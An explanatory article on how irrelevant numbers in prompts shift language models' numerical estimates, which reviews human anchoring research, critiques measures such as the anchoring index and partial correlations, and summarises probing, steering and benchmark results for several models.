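# How irrelevant numbers in a prompt shift language models' estimates and decisions

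## Irrelevant numbers, anchoring and how a shift is measured

Anchoring is the tendency of a numerical estimate to move towards a number that came shortly before it, even if that number has nothing to do with the question. People usually guess higher after considering a high number than after considering a low one. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, and researchers have more recently found something similar in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ordinary prompts often contain numbers, so the effect matters to anyone who asks a model to estimate a price, a risk or a date.

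*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) includes a pair of prompts that differ only in an irrelevant number. One begins "The slot machine stopped on 64" and then asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died. The other replaces 64 with 79. A control prompt contains only the question. Gandhi died at 78, and the slot machine number is irrelevant to his age, so a model should answer all three prompts alike. If its answers are higher after 79 than after 64, the number has shifted them.

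An anchor is a number in the prompt that a later estimate moves towards. An irrelevant number is one that gives a well-informed reader no reason to change the answer. An anchor can be relevant, as the asking price of a house can be to its valuation, and an irrelevant number, such as a page number in most prompts, may not move the estimate at all. A model's susceptibility is how far its answers move when someone adds or changes an irrelevant number.

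### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The standard human experiment comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. For each question, an experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

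The anchoring index puts results like these on a common scale. It divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that people adopted the anchors as their estimates. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human range at roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so the wheel result is slightly below that range.

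The index can mislead in three ways. First, it doesn't show whether the two anchors had equal effects. Medians of 25 and 45 yield 0.36 whether people with no anchor would have said 25, 35 or 45, so comparing the anchors' effects requires a control group. Second, the index depends on the choice of anchors. If slot-machine results of 64 and 79 moved a model's answer by three years, the index would be 3/15, or 0.2, but if 64 and 6,400 produced the same movement, it would be about 0.0005. Third, some researchers, including Huang and colleagues, take the absolute value, which counts a movement away from the anchor as if it were a movement towards it, whereas a signed index distinguishes the two.

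### Comparing with a number and merely meeting one

Participants in the wheel experiment, unlike models given the slot-machine prompts, had to say whether the true answer was higher or lower than the number, so they had to treat the number as a possible answer. Most human studies of anchoring use this comparative procedure. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) asked whether a number affects people's estimates even when they aren't told to make the comparison. For example, someone who has just written down a friend's street number wouldn't normally compare it with the number of doctors in town, but it might still affect their guess about the doctors.

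In their first study, students drew a slip from a bag, and every slip with an anchor on it had the number 1,930. Some students compared this number with the number of countries in the United Nations, others with the number of physicians in the local phone book. Everyone then estimated the number of UN countries, which was 159 at the time. The anchor raised estimates even after the comparison with physicians, but only among students who rated their own knowledge as low. The effect size, as a correlation, was 0.37 after the comparison with UN countries and 0.25 after the comparison with physicians, but the study could not establish that the two effects differed.

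In the second study, 549 students each copied down an "identification number" between 1928 and 1935, checked some property of it and later estimated how many physicians the phone book listed. Most groups did not compare the identification number with the number of physicians. The effect grew with the attention that the check required. It was small (0.16) for students who noted only the colour of the ink, moderate (0.29) for those who checked the number against 1920 or 1940, and large (0.48) for a group that did compare it with the number of physicians. Students who only counted its digits did not differ reliably from the control group. Most participants denied any influence, but those who did still gave a mean estimate of 322 physicians, against 221 in the control group. That difference is about 6% of the distance from the control mean to the anchor.

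In a third study, students copied out numbers around 4,500, supposedly for a handwriting survey, and then estimated how many current students would get cancer within 40 years. Copying 35 numbers raised the estimates, but copying seven did not. The effect was fairly small (0.19) and had disappeared by the next few questions.

Later attempts to show that mere exposure to a number shifts estimates have mostly failed. The best-known design comes from Critcher and Gilovich, who in 2008 asked people to predict what share of a new phone's sales would come from the United States. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated this with 6,826 people, asking about sales in each participant's own region, and obtained averages of 49.9% and 49.0%. The effect fell from 0.30 to 0.04 standard deviations,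 which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The original researchers had worried that a computer keyboard might itself prime numbers, so 11 sites ran the task on paper, where the small difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The anchoring index was about 0.08 in the original study and about 0.01 in the large replication.

Shanks and colleagues (2020) ran three further studies with the same basic method in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* They also found no significant effect of incidental numbers, but they did find robust anchoring with the comparative procedure. They concluded that people have to think explicitly about an anchor for it to affect their estimates. FORRT's public record of replication attempts in psychology includes a failed, highly powered replication of *Subliminal anchoring*, in which numbers are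 shown too briefly for conscious perception. It also lists a successful replication of *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, a 1995 study that used the comparative procedure.

None of these teams repeated the copying tasks of Wilson and colleagues, and reading a phone's name takes far less attention than copying 35 numbers by hand. A small effect still seems possible in people who attend closely to a number and know little about the question. But the slot-machine prompts are a case of mere exposure, since nobody asks the model to compare 64 with Gandhi's age, and the human evidence for an effect of mere exposure is weak. A large effect in a model would therefore be a poor match for what people do, even though both are called anchoring. It may matter that a person may only glance at a phone's name, whereas a language model processes every part of its prompt.

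### Why anchors move people

Psychologists have offered several explanations, and each suggests a different thing to look for in a model.

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment, which Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) call the traditional account. It holds that people start at the anchor, move in the direction that seems right and stop too soon. To support it, Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512 respectively, and the correct answer is 40,320. Students apparently worked out the first few steps and extrapolated, so the descending order, with its higher partial result, led to higher guesses. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* has since challenged this account, reporting no evidence that people adjust in one direction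 from an anchor. FORRT's entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists one failed and one mixed replication of a study of what makes people adjust further, though the mixed one still found robust anchoring.

The selective recall theory places the cause earlier, in memory. It holds that people who have considered whether the African share of the UN is 65% recall facts that would fit a figure near 65%, then base their estimate on this lopsided sample of what they know. Replication research casts some doubt on this theory too. FORRT's entry on *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* lists a 2019 failure by Harris and colleagues to reproduce one of the theory's key results.

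Priming requires no comparison. A number that someone has just processed comes to mind more easily and so becomes a candidate answer to whatever question follows, which means guesses after 79 should gather near 79. A broader version holds that a general sense of largeness or smallness carries over, rather than the particular number. A large number should then raise guesses even on a scale where it would be an absurd answer. For example, a long distance in metres might raise a later guess at a weight in kilograms.

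### Degrees of irrelevance, and two lookalikes

Whether a shift counts as an error depends on what the reader could have learned from the number. The clearest error is an estimate that follows a random number, such as the result of a slot machine or a wheel of fortune, because that number has no connection with the question. Even then, asking whether the answer is "higher or lower than 64" may suggest that the person asking chose 64 for a reason.

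Irrelevance is harder to judge when the number is the true value of something else. Huang and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses a company's share price after hearing the prices of other companies in the same industry. Anyone who already knows the price should ignore the others, but someone who has no idea might reasonably use them as a rough guide to scale and adjust their guess. A friend's street number is also a true value of something else, but it gives no such hint about the number of doctors in town. Because numbers of this kind vary in relevance, an experimenter has to show how irrelevant a given one is.

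Other numbers could carry information about the quantity being estimated. Wilson and colleagues cite a study in which estate agents valued a house after reading a packet that included its asking price, and valued it lower when the price was lower. They remark that this is hardly surprising, since owners do not pick asking prices at random. One of Huang and colleagues' test questions, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, arguably belongs here too. A reader who knows nothing about fjords could take 2,500 as a sign of the right order of magnitude. A model that shifts its estimate towards such a number may be reasoning soundly from a misleading hint.

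A stray number can also change an answer in two other ways that can look like anchoring. In one, the model includes the number in a calculation where it doesn't belong. Suppose a word problem reads, "Ana has 12 apples and buys 5 more, and her brother is 9 years old. How many apples does she have?" The answer is 17, but a model that adds all three numbers will reply 26. Anchoring on 9 would have pulled the answer below 17, whereas the mistaken addition raises it by exactly 9, the brother's age.

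Learning from examples can also look like anchoring. A prompt may list several towns with their populations in thousands and then ask for the population of one more. If the model replies "40" where it would otherwise have written "40,000", it has picked up the unit, as the user presumably wanted. If the towns are neighbours of similar size, their populations may also be evidence about the missing one. Before calling a shift anchoring, a researcher has to rule out that the model learned something about the format or the quantity from the earlier numbers.

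### What happens between the prompt and the answer

Researchers can look inside a language model as they cannot look inside a participant, but doing so requires some vocabulary.

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or groups of digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) examined six models in which every whole number from 0 to 999 is a single token. These models therefore receive "64" and "79" as two separate tokens, and nothing in the tokens themselves shows that 79 is 15 more than 64. The models have to learn that from their training text.

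The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises every list and can mix in information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. By the end of the slot-machine prompt, the hidden state of the last token may hold information about Gandhi, the 79, and the fact that the question is about an age.

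A probe is a simple model that researchers fit to estimate a quantity from hidden states. The most common kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant (w · h + b). Researchers choose the weights using cases where they know the right quantity, then test the probe on others. Marjieh and colleagues fitted two probes to the open model Llama-3.1-8b, using 9,500 random pairs of numbers. After a prompt that asked how similar two numbers are, one probe estimated how far apart they were in size (on a logarithmic scale), and the other estimated how many single-digit changes would turn one into the other. The part of a hidden state from which a probe can estimate the size of a quantity is a magnitude representation.

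After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A researcher can let the model answer many times and collect the replies, or work with the probabilities directly. Owusu and Feldman do the latter. For the Gandhi question they fix nine candidate answers: 64, 67, 70, 72, 74, 76, 77, 78 and 79. They score each candidate by the average logarithm of its tokens' probabilities, so that a longer answer suffers no penalty for its length, and convert the scores s into probabilities that sum to one:

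P(candidate i) = exp(s_i) / [exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_9)]

The model's expected answer is the sum of each candidate multiplied by its probability. The expected-value shift is the change in that answer when an anchor is added to the prompt. The model's certainty is the highest of the nine probabilities before an anchor is added.

### Why a moved answer need not mean a moved magnitude

The expected answer can rise after the prompt with 79 just because the model has become more likely to repeat a number from its prompt, since 79 is itself one of the candidate answers. A rise is therefore not enough to conclude that the model now represents Gandhi's age as larger. Suppose a model has no preference among the nine candidates, so that each has a probability of 1/9 and the expected answer is 73.0. If the anchor only makes the token "79" twice as likely as each of the others, its probability becomes 0.2,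 the others have 0.1 each, and the expected answer rises to 73.6.

Irrelevant numbers may also shift estimates through resemblance between strings of digits. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. Difference in size alone accounted for about 61% of the variation in the ratings, difference in digits alone for about 21%, and the two together for about 73%. Telling the models that the items were integers reduced the figure for digits to about 16%. The researchers also tested choices in which size and digits favor different answers. For example, a model had to pick whether 231 or 357 was closer to a target concentration of 331. The correct choice is 357, which is only 26 away, but 231 differs from the target by a single digit. Bias toward numbers with similar digits led models to wrong answers.

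The Gandhi candidates are ambiguous in the same way. Seven of the nine begin with a 7, like the high anchor, and the other two begin with a 6, like the low anchor. A preference for numbers that look like 79 would raise the expected answer in much the same way as a higher estimate of Gandhi's age.

A probe helps, but its results can be hard to interpret. The magnitude representation of Gandhi's age might stay the same while the last layers shift probability towards the number in the prompt. The representation might also shift slightly without changing the most likely answer. And since the hidden state can hold the slot machine's 79 alongside the age, researchers using a carelessly designed probe may mistake the 79 for the age.

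A study can make three separate claims about an anchor: that it changed the model's answer, that it changed the model's internal representation, and that the change in the representation caused the change in the answer. Answers alone can establish the first claim, and a well-designed probe can support the second. Even if the answer and the representation changed together, the anchor could have affected each by a separate route. To test the causal claim, a researcher has to alter the hidden state directly, keep the prompt the same, and check whether the answer changes too.

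## When a prompt lists the values of other people and places

People often start a prompt with a few example questions and answers to show the model what kind of reply they want, a method called few-shot prompting. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* to test whether the numbers in the examples carry over into the model's next answer, and whether they also shift its representation of magnitude.

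One of their prompts lists the areas of four places (131 for Anaheim, 120 for Saanen, 131 for Yazd and 135 for Gdynia) before a question about the area of Sapporo, a large city in northern Japan. The prompt gives no units, but the figures are in square kilometres, and their mean is 129.25. Sapporo is nearly nine times as large, at 1,121.26 square kilometres in April 2025, according to the City of Sapporo's *SAPPORO 2025 Facts and Figures* (2025). A model that has learned this figure should answer about 1,121 whether the other places are large or small. If it answers 400, the examples are a likely cause.

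### Six attributes and four models

The experiment covered three attributes of people (year of birth, year of death and the year they started working) and three of places (area, elevation and population). The team asked each model 1,000 questions about each attribute. Each question came after k examples about other people or places, in no particular order.

The four models, all open and from 2024, are Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and 32B. The number before the B is how many billions of parameters the model has, which are the numbers adjusted during training. With a small and a large model from each family, the team could compare sizes without also changing the developer. They discarded replies from which they couldn't extract a number, fewer than 20% of the total.

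This experiment compares answers to different questions, some asked after high examples and some after low ones, so the analysis has to account for the true answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 for Sapporo after examples that average 129, and 50 for a small town after examples that average 900. The answer for Sapporo is higher because Sapporo is bigger, and that difference could hide a pull toward the examples. The simplest test would be to ask about Sapporo twice, once after a list of small places and once after a list of large ones, which would avoid this problem.

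### What the correlation measures

Takagi and colleagues did this with a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two variables once a third has been allowed for. Call the model's output O, the mean of the example answers M and the true answer A. The formula is:

r(O, M | A) = [r(O, M) − r(O, A) × r(M, A)] / √[(1 − r(O, A)²) × (1 − r(M, A)²)]

Each r on the right is a Spearman correlation, which uses each value's rank (lowest, second lowest and so on) instead of the value itself. This keeps a few absurd answers from dominating the result and lets the team treat populations in the millions and years in the 1900s the same way.

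Suppose, for example, that the output has a correlation of 0.30 with the example mean and 0.80 with the truth, and that the examples are unrelated to the truth. The numerator of the formula is then 0.30 − 0.80 × 0 = 0.30, and the denominator is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6, so the partial correlation is 0.30/0.6 = 0.50. It is larger than the raw correlation because the truth already accounts for 64% of the variation in the ranks of the answers. The examples account for 9% of the total variation, which is a quarter of the remaining 36%.

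So the measure shows how closely the order of a model's leftover errors follows the order of the examples, but not how far any answer moved. Suppose five cities each cover 500 square kilometres, so there are no differences in true area to adjust for, and the example means are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. One model answers 496, 497, 498, 499 and 500, and another answers 300, 350, 400, 450 and 500. Both models have a rank correlation of 1 with the examples, but the anchoring index, taken between the lowest and highest example means, is 4/400, or 0.01, for the first model and 200/400, or 0.5, for the second.

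Differences in accuracy also make models harder to compare. If the output's correlation with the truth is 0.95 rather than 0.80, the same raw correlation of 0.30 gives a partial correlation of about 0.96. A model that is almost always right could therefore score very high because its tiny errors happen to line up with the examples.

### More examples, smaller models

In all four models, the partial correlation between the outputs and the example means rose steadily with the number of examples, and in both families it was higher for the smaller model. Takagi and colleagues conclude that examples can systematically skew numerical answers and that larger models are less affected.

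The formula probably doesn't explain the difference between smaller and larger models. Larger models usually recall more facts correctly, and greater accuracy inflates the partial correlation for a given raw correlation, so the formula should have made larger models look more influenced by the examples, the opposite of what the team found. Still, the comparison covers only two pairs of models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. It also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a smaller model's answers might follow the examples more consistently without moving further towards them.

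The team tested whether incidental features of the prompts mattered. Removing the line breaks between examples or sorting the answers in ascending order made no systematic difference. Spreading the example values more widely within each prompt slightly lowered the correlation when prompts contained eight examples. They attribute this to the lists having more similar means when each contains both high and low values, which leaves less variation for the answers to follow.

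This check also helps show whether a model uses the whole list or only the number nearest the question. The Sapporo prompt can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because its last example is 135 and the mean is about 129. If eight example values varied independently, the last would correlate with their mean at only 1/√8, or about 0.35. The answers of a model that copied from the last example alone should then correlate much less with the mean. The small drop suggests that models use several examples, although the strength of this evidence depends on how widely the values in the varied lists differed.

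### Are the examples irrelevant?

The examples that Takagi and colleagues call irrelevant are true answers to the same kind of question. They are irrelevant to someone who already knows the area of Sapporo, but a reader who doesn't can learn from them.

The examples show, among other things, which unit to use. An area of 131 square kilometres is about 51 square miles, so a model that knows Anaheim's area can infer from the answer 131 that the user wants square kilometres. Without examples, a model might reasonably give Sapporo's area as 433, its size in square miles, so the examples would improve the answer while moving it away from 130. However, units are unlikely to explain the main finding. Every list of areas uses the same unit, so learning it should affect answers after high and low examples in much the same way.

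The examples may also affect how a model interprets the question. The city's total area is 1,121.26 square kilometres, but its own figures also include 575.84 of planning areas and 239.69 of densely inhabited districts. If a model answered 240 after seeing four compact places, its estimate would seem to have shifted towards their areas, but the model might instead have used a narrower sense of "area".

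A more serious objection is that the examples are evidence about the likely range. Someone might vaguely guess that Sapporo covers 1,000 square kilometres and take the four listed places as typical of what the questioner asks about. If they trust the guess and the list equally, a sensible compromise on a logarithmic scale is √(1,000 × 130), or about 360. Someone who gives the guess a hundred times as much weight as the list would say about 980. Neither is making an obvious mistake, given what they know. A narrow list makes the inference more tempting, since a reader who has seen four answers between 120 and 135 may well expect the next one to fall in that range too.

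Psychologists have studied this kind of learning separately from anchoring. Schweickart's doctoral thesis, *Information Uptake* (2015), describes a procedure called seeding, in which people estimate a set of quantities, such as the populations of countries, learn the true values for some of them, and then estimate the whole set again. Their estimates improve even for the countries whose populations they didn't learn, and the benefit can last at least four months. A shift after seeing other countries' values can therefore be a success in seeding research, although anchoring research counts any movement towards the number as a bias. Schweickart attributes much of this difference to the credibility of the source. Seeds are true values, whereas experimenters usually discredit anchors at the outset, for example by saying that they are random.

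The Sapporo prompt looks more like seeding than a wheel of fortune. Researchers who study seeding also distinguish knowing a quantity's range from knowing how items rank within it. Someone may know that Switzerland has a small population without knowing what counts as small, so learning a few other populations gives them a better scale. Likewise, a model might store that Sapporo is large for a city and rely on the examples to turn "large" into a number. It would then answer too low after a list of small places, because it took the list as a guide to the whole range.

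Models should rely less on examples of this kind as their knowledge grows, so larger models may shift less simply because they can recall more of the answers. *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge* (2024) is consistent with this explanation. It describes larger models as having deeper prior knowledge, which conflicting examples fail to override. The partial correlation controls for the true answer but not for what each model would have said without examples. To separate knowledge from resistance to distraction, a researcher could compare a small and a large model only on questions that both answer correctly without examples. If the small model still shifted more, better recall alone would not explain the difference.

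An average pull can also hide different behaviour from one question to the next. When people receive numerical advice, their final estimates move about 30% of the way towards it on average, but Schweickart points out that few individuals move by 30%. Many ignore the advice, some adopt it outright and others settle somewhere in between. Similarly, a model could recall Sapporo's area perfectly but copy an example when asked about an obscure village. Copying when the model can't recall the answer would be much less worrying than distortion of facts it could otherwise recall, but one correlation across 1,000 questions doesn't show which is happening.

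In an earlier paper, published in Japanese, the same group tried examples with less bearing on the question. *大規模言語モデルにおいて数値属性間で共有されるスケーリングベクトルの解析とその応用* (峰岸, 高木 and colleagues, 2025) keeps the final question fixed and changes the example before it. One prompt gives the elevation of Erie as 223 and then asks in what year Otto Ohlendorf died. Another instead gives the elevation of Aydın as 65. A town's elevation is no guide to a year of death, so a shift here would be much harder to defend as learning. The design also allows the direct comparison that the later experiment lacks. However, the result the group singles out is that years of birth and death were easily affected. There the example again has some bearing on the answer, since a year of birth at least shows that the answer should be a year and perhaps suggests a period.

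### Reading a quantity from the question mark

To see whether the examples also changed something inside the models, Takagi and colleagues fitted probes using partial least squares. A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, and the team had only 1,000 training questions per attribute. With more weights than questions, an ordinary probe can fit the training questions perfectly and then fail on new ones. Partial least squares lowers this risk by first reducing each hidden state to a few numbers, chosen because they vary with the quantity of interest.

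The method starts with a table X, which has one row for the hidden state of each training question, and a list Y of the true answers. For each entry in the hidden state, it measures how closely the values rise and fall with the answers, and it uses the results as weights that define a direction. Each hidden state's position along this direction is a single number, its score. The method then removes what this direction captured and finds another direction in what remains. After m rounds, each hidden state has m scores, and an ordinary regression turns them into an estimate. The scores are Z = XW and the estimates are Ŷ = ZC, where W holds the weights for the m directions and C holds the regression coefficients.

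In a toy example with four cities and two positions per hidden state, the true values, measured from their average, are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The numbers in the first position are −2, −1, 1 and 2, and those in the second are 0, −1, 0 and 1. Each position's weight is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the true values, which is 14 for the first and 4 for the second. Each city's score is the weighted sum of its two numbers, which gives −28, −18, 14 and 32. Regression rescales these scores to about −2.5, −1.6, 1.3 and 2.9, close to the true values. The first position, which follows the true values more closely, contributes most of the estimate.

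The team applied their fitted probes to prompts with eight examples. They used the hidden state at the question mark that ends the final question, such as "What is the area of Sapporo?", where the model has processed the examples and the city's name but has not yet produced an answer. The probe's estimate from this state is called the internal value, I. At every layer, the team calculated two partial correlations, again controlling for the true answer, A. The first is between the example mean, M, and the internal value, written r(M, I | A), and the second is between the internal value and the output, O, written r(I, O | A). For each of the six attributes, they used the three values of m that had worked best in ordinary probing, and they averaged the 18 results.

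### From the examples to the internal value

The internal value tended to be higher when the mean of the examples was higher, even after controlling for the true value. In the Llama models, this link grew through the early layers, peaked around the middle of the network and then declined. In the Qwen models, it fell at first, then rose more slowly than in Llama and reached a second peak in the late layers. Takagi and colleagues suggest that Llama extracts the relevant information from the examples early and then uses it, and that the families differ because of their architecture or training.

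The late decline in Llama doesn't show that the model has corrected itself, because the relevant information may already have passed from the question mark to later tokens by the upper layers. A label that introduces the answer follows the question mark, and the model produces Sapporo's area from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Tokens after the question mark can draw on it at any layer.

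The team also found that the values of m that best captured the influence of the examples were much smaller than those needed for ordinary probing. They infer that interference from the prompt lies along few directions in the hidden state. Choosing m to maximise a correlation tends to inflate that correlation, but this doesn't affect the layer profiles, because for those the team chose m by how well it fitted the true answers.

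It is less clear what the internal value represents. The probe learned a direction along which hidden states vary with the size of the requested quantity. If the model also records the typical size of the examples along that direction, the probe's estimate for Sapporo will include that size and fall, even if the model's stored knowledge of Sapporo is intact. This is possible under the team's own hypothesis that different quantities share parts of the hidden state, which the same paper studies in correlated attributes such as area and population. The result shows that the examples affect the part of the hidden state from which the probe estimates the area, but it doesn't establish that the model now represents Sapporo as smaller.

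### From the internal value to the answer

The internal value was also related to the output, but more weakly than to the examples, and this difference was larger in the larger models. Takagi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness. In their view, the examples disturb a large model's internal state too, but the model still retrieves the right fact, perhaps through nonlinear or high-dimensional processes that a linear probe would miss.

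This is plausible, but a wider gap would also appear if the internal value had no influence on the answer. If the examples affect the internal value and the answer separately, the expected correlation between the two is roughly the product of their correlations with the examples. As an invented illustration, the correlation between examples and internal value could be 0.6 in both a small and a large model, and the correlation between examples and answer could be 0.5 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one.

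| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples and internal value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Examples and output | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Internal value and output, with separate routes | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Gap between the two links | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The gap grows from 0.30 to 0.48 only because the large model's output follows the examples less closely, which the behavioural experiment had already shown. The wider gap therefore adds little evidence about how large models resist the examples. A more informative analysis would control for both the truth and the example mean when correlating the internal value with the output. If a correlation remained, a shared response to the examples could not fully explain it. The paper's method can control for only one variable at a time, which Takagi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

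They also acknowledge that they found no single subspace, or set of directions, that represents every kind of number in the same way. The results are consistent with partly overlapping representations, in which some quantities interfere with one another more than others do. They don't support the simpler idea that a model has a single representation of "large" and "small" that any number in the prompt can shift.

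Stronger evidence that magnitude representations affect answers comes from an intervention in the group's Japanese paper. 峰岸 and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B in what year Diana Mosley was born and told it to reply in one word. The unaltered model answered 1910. They then added multiples of a direction v, taken from a probe for birth years, to the hidden states of four tokens at the tenth layer:

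new hidden state = old hidden state + α × v

The weight α ran from about −21 to 19 in 21 steps. The answer was 1960 at one extreme and 1848 at the other. The prompt stayed the same, so the change to the hidden state must have caused the change in the answer. The answers moved in jumps, with several neighbouring weights producing the same year, but never reversed direction.

This shows that a shift along the birth-year direction can change the birth year a model gives. Neither paper tests whether examples in a prompt work through such a shift. A list of other people's birth years might change the answer by another route, or move the hidden state too little to matter. To test this, a researcher could measure how far the list moves the hidden state along v, undo exactly that movement while leaving the list in the prompt, and see whether the original answer returns. Causal tracing, which transfers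 hidden states between runs of a model, follows a similar logic.

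## A slot-machine number before a factual question

A slot-machine result can't inform a guess about the weight of a pelican, unlike the areas of four other places, which can inform a guess about Sapporo. Huang and colleagues built SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions with uninformative numbers like the slot-machine result, and tested eleven models on it. Forty of the questions come after an unrelated sentence containing a number, and the other 60 follow the comparative procedure from human studies.

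### Two kinds of prompt

Both kinds of prompt begin by telling the model to answer briefly, avoid full sentences, never refuse, give at least an estimate, and write any number without spaces and in the question's units. One of the 40 prompts then continues, "The slot machine stopped on 114. What is the weight of a pelican (kg)?" The control prompt has the same instructions and question but omits the sentence about the slot machine.

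A comparative prompt has two turns. After the standing instructions, the first turn reads, "How many fjords are there in Norway? Is it higher or lower than 2500?" and ends by requesting only "Higher" or "Lower" as a reply. The second turn repeats the fjord question without the comparison, and the model gives a number. Separate runs use different anchors. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, extracts the values from all the replies.

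Only the 40 unrelated numbers clearly meet the definition of an irrelevant number. In one item, 939 socks in a drawer come before a question about how many billion trees grow in the Amazon. In another, 514 phone notifications come before a question about how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. The comparative anchors all lie between half and twice the true value, so a model that couldn't otherwise estimate the answer would get fairly close by staying near either anchor. For example, avocado growers use 6.9 billion cubic metres of water each year, and the anchors for that question are 3.65 and 10.85.

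In the comparative format, the model's first reply also constrains its second. A model that has just answered "Higher" to 10.85 must now give a number above 10.85 or contradict itself. If it tends to answer "Higher" whatever the anchor, consistency alone could produce a large gap between its estimates after the low and high anchors.

### Questions chosen for being unfamiliar

Human annotators wrote a few seed questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, generated more on the same pattern. The annotators then kept questions that had a verifiable answer, added variety in topic and wording, and were unlikely to appear in the training data of common models. For example, a question about how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter met the training-data criterion, though one about its height would not. The annotators looked up the true values online and sent feedback to DeepSeek-R1 until they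 had enough good questions. Huang and colleagues also report testing models to make sure they did not already know the answers.

Unfamiliar questions make an effect easier to detect, but the results don't show how often a stray number would change the answer to an ordinary question. The difference between the two kinds of question could be large. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a median anchoring index of exactly 0 for the open model gpt-oss-120B on general-knowledge questions, and of 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. The paper points out that in the second case the model has no information except the anchor.

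Some of the comparative questions have no correct answer. One asks how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, and the benchmark lists $15.50 as the true value, which can only be a typical price. When Jhang (2026) reused the benchmark in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, only 36 of the 60 comparative questions met the requirement of a standalone, positive, factual answer. Jhang also replaced their anchors with the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, so that both differed from the truth by the same factor.

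### Two scoring rules

For each comparative question, Huang and colleagues collected 100 answers after the low anchor and 100 after the high one. They took the median of each group and calculated the absolute value of the anchoring index. They also ran a t-test, which gives the probability p of finding a difference in averages at least as large as the observed one if the anchors had no effect. They counted a question as anchored if the absolute index was above 0.4 and p was below 0.05.

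Suppose a model's median estimate for the avocado question is 5.0 after the low anchor and 8.6 after the high one. The index is

(8.6 − 5.0) / (10.85 − 3.65) = 3.6 / 7.2 = 0.5

The question counts if p is also below 0.05. The medians would have to differ by 2.88 billion cubic metres to reach the threshold of 0.4.

For each of the other 40 questions, the team collected 100 answers with the unrelated sentence and 100 without it, and matched them up in pairs. They measured the shift by relative error:

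relative error = average of |answer with number − answer without number| / |answer without number|

For example, a model's answers to the pelican question might be 10, 12 and 8 kg without the slot machine and 14, 12 and 10 kg with it. Paired in order, the answers have relative differences of 4/10, 0 and 2/8, which average about 0.22. The question counts as anchored if this average is above 0.2 and a paired t-test, which examines the differences within pairs, gives p below 0.05.

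Before analyzing the results, the team discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers, dropped replies from which the small model couldn't extract a number, and excluded any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group or fewer than 30 usable pairs. They also capped the index and the relative error at 1 for each question so that a few very large shifts would not dominate the averages.

The two scores are on different scales. Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower shrinks by 15 centimetres, and says 21 after reading about 514 notifications. The relative error is 6/15, or 0.4, but the answer has moved only 6/499 of the way to the anchor, or about 1%. So a relative error of 0.5 doesn't mean that a model moved halfway to the anchor, and it isn't the same size of effect as an index of 0.5.

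### Results for eleven models

The table gives each model's average scores and the share of its scored questions that counted as anchored.

| Model | Index, comparative questions | Comparative questions anchored | Relative error, unrelated numbers | Unrelated-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.500 | 50.0% | 0.540 | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.618 | 47.7% | 0.623 | 67.5% |
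| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.590 | 58.6% | 0.299 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.463 | 43.3% | 0.233 | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.606 | 63.0% | 0.230 | 34.2% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 0.389 | 38.5% | 0.332 | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.394 | 38.3% | 0.270 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 0.164 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 0.114 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.321 | 33.3% | 0.080 | 5.0% |
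| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 0.112 | 15.0% |

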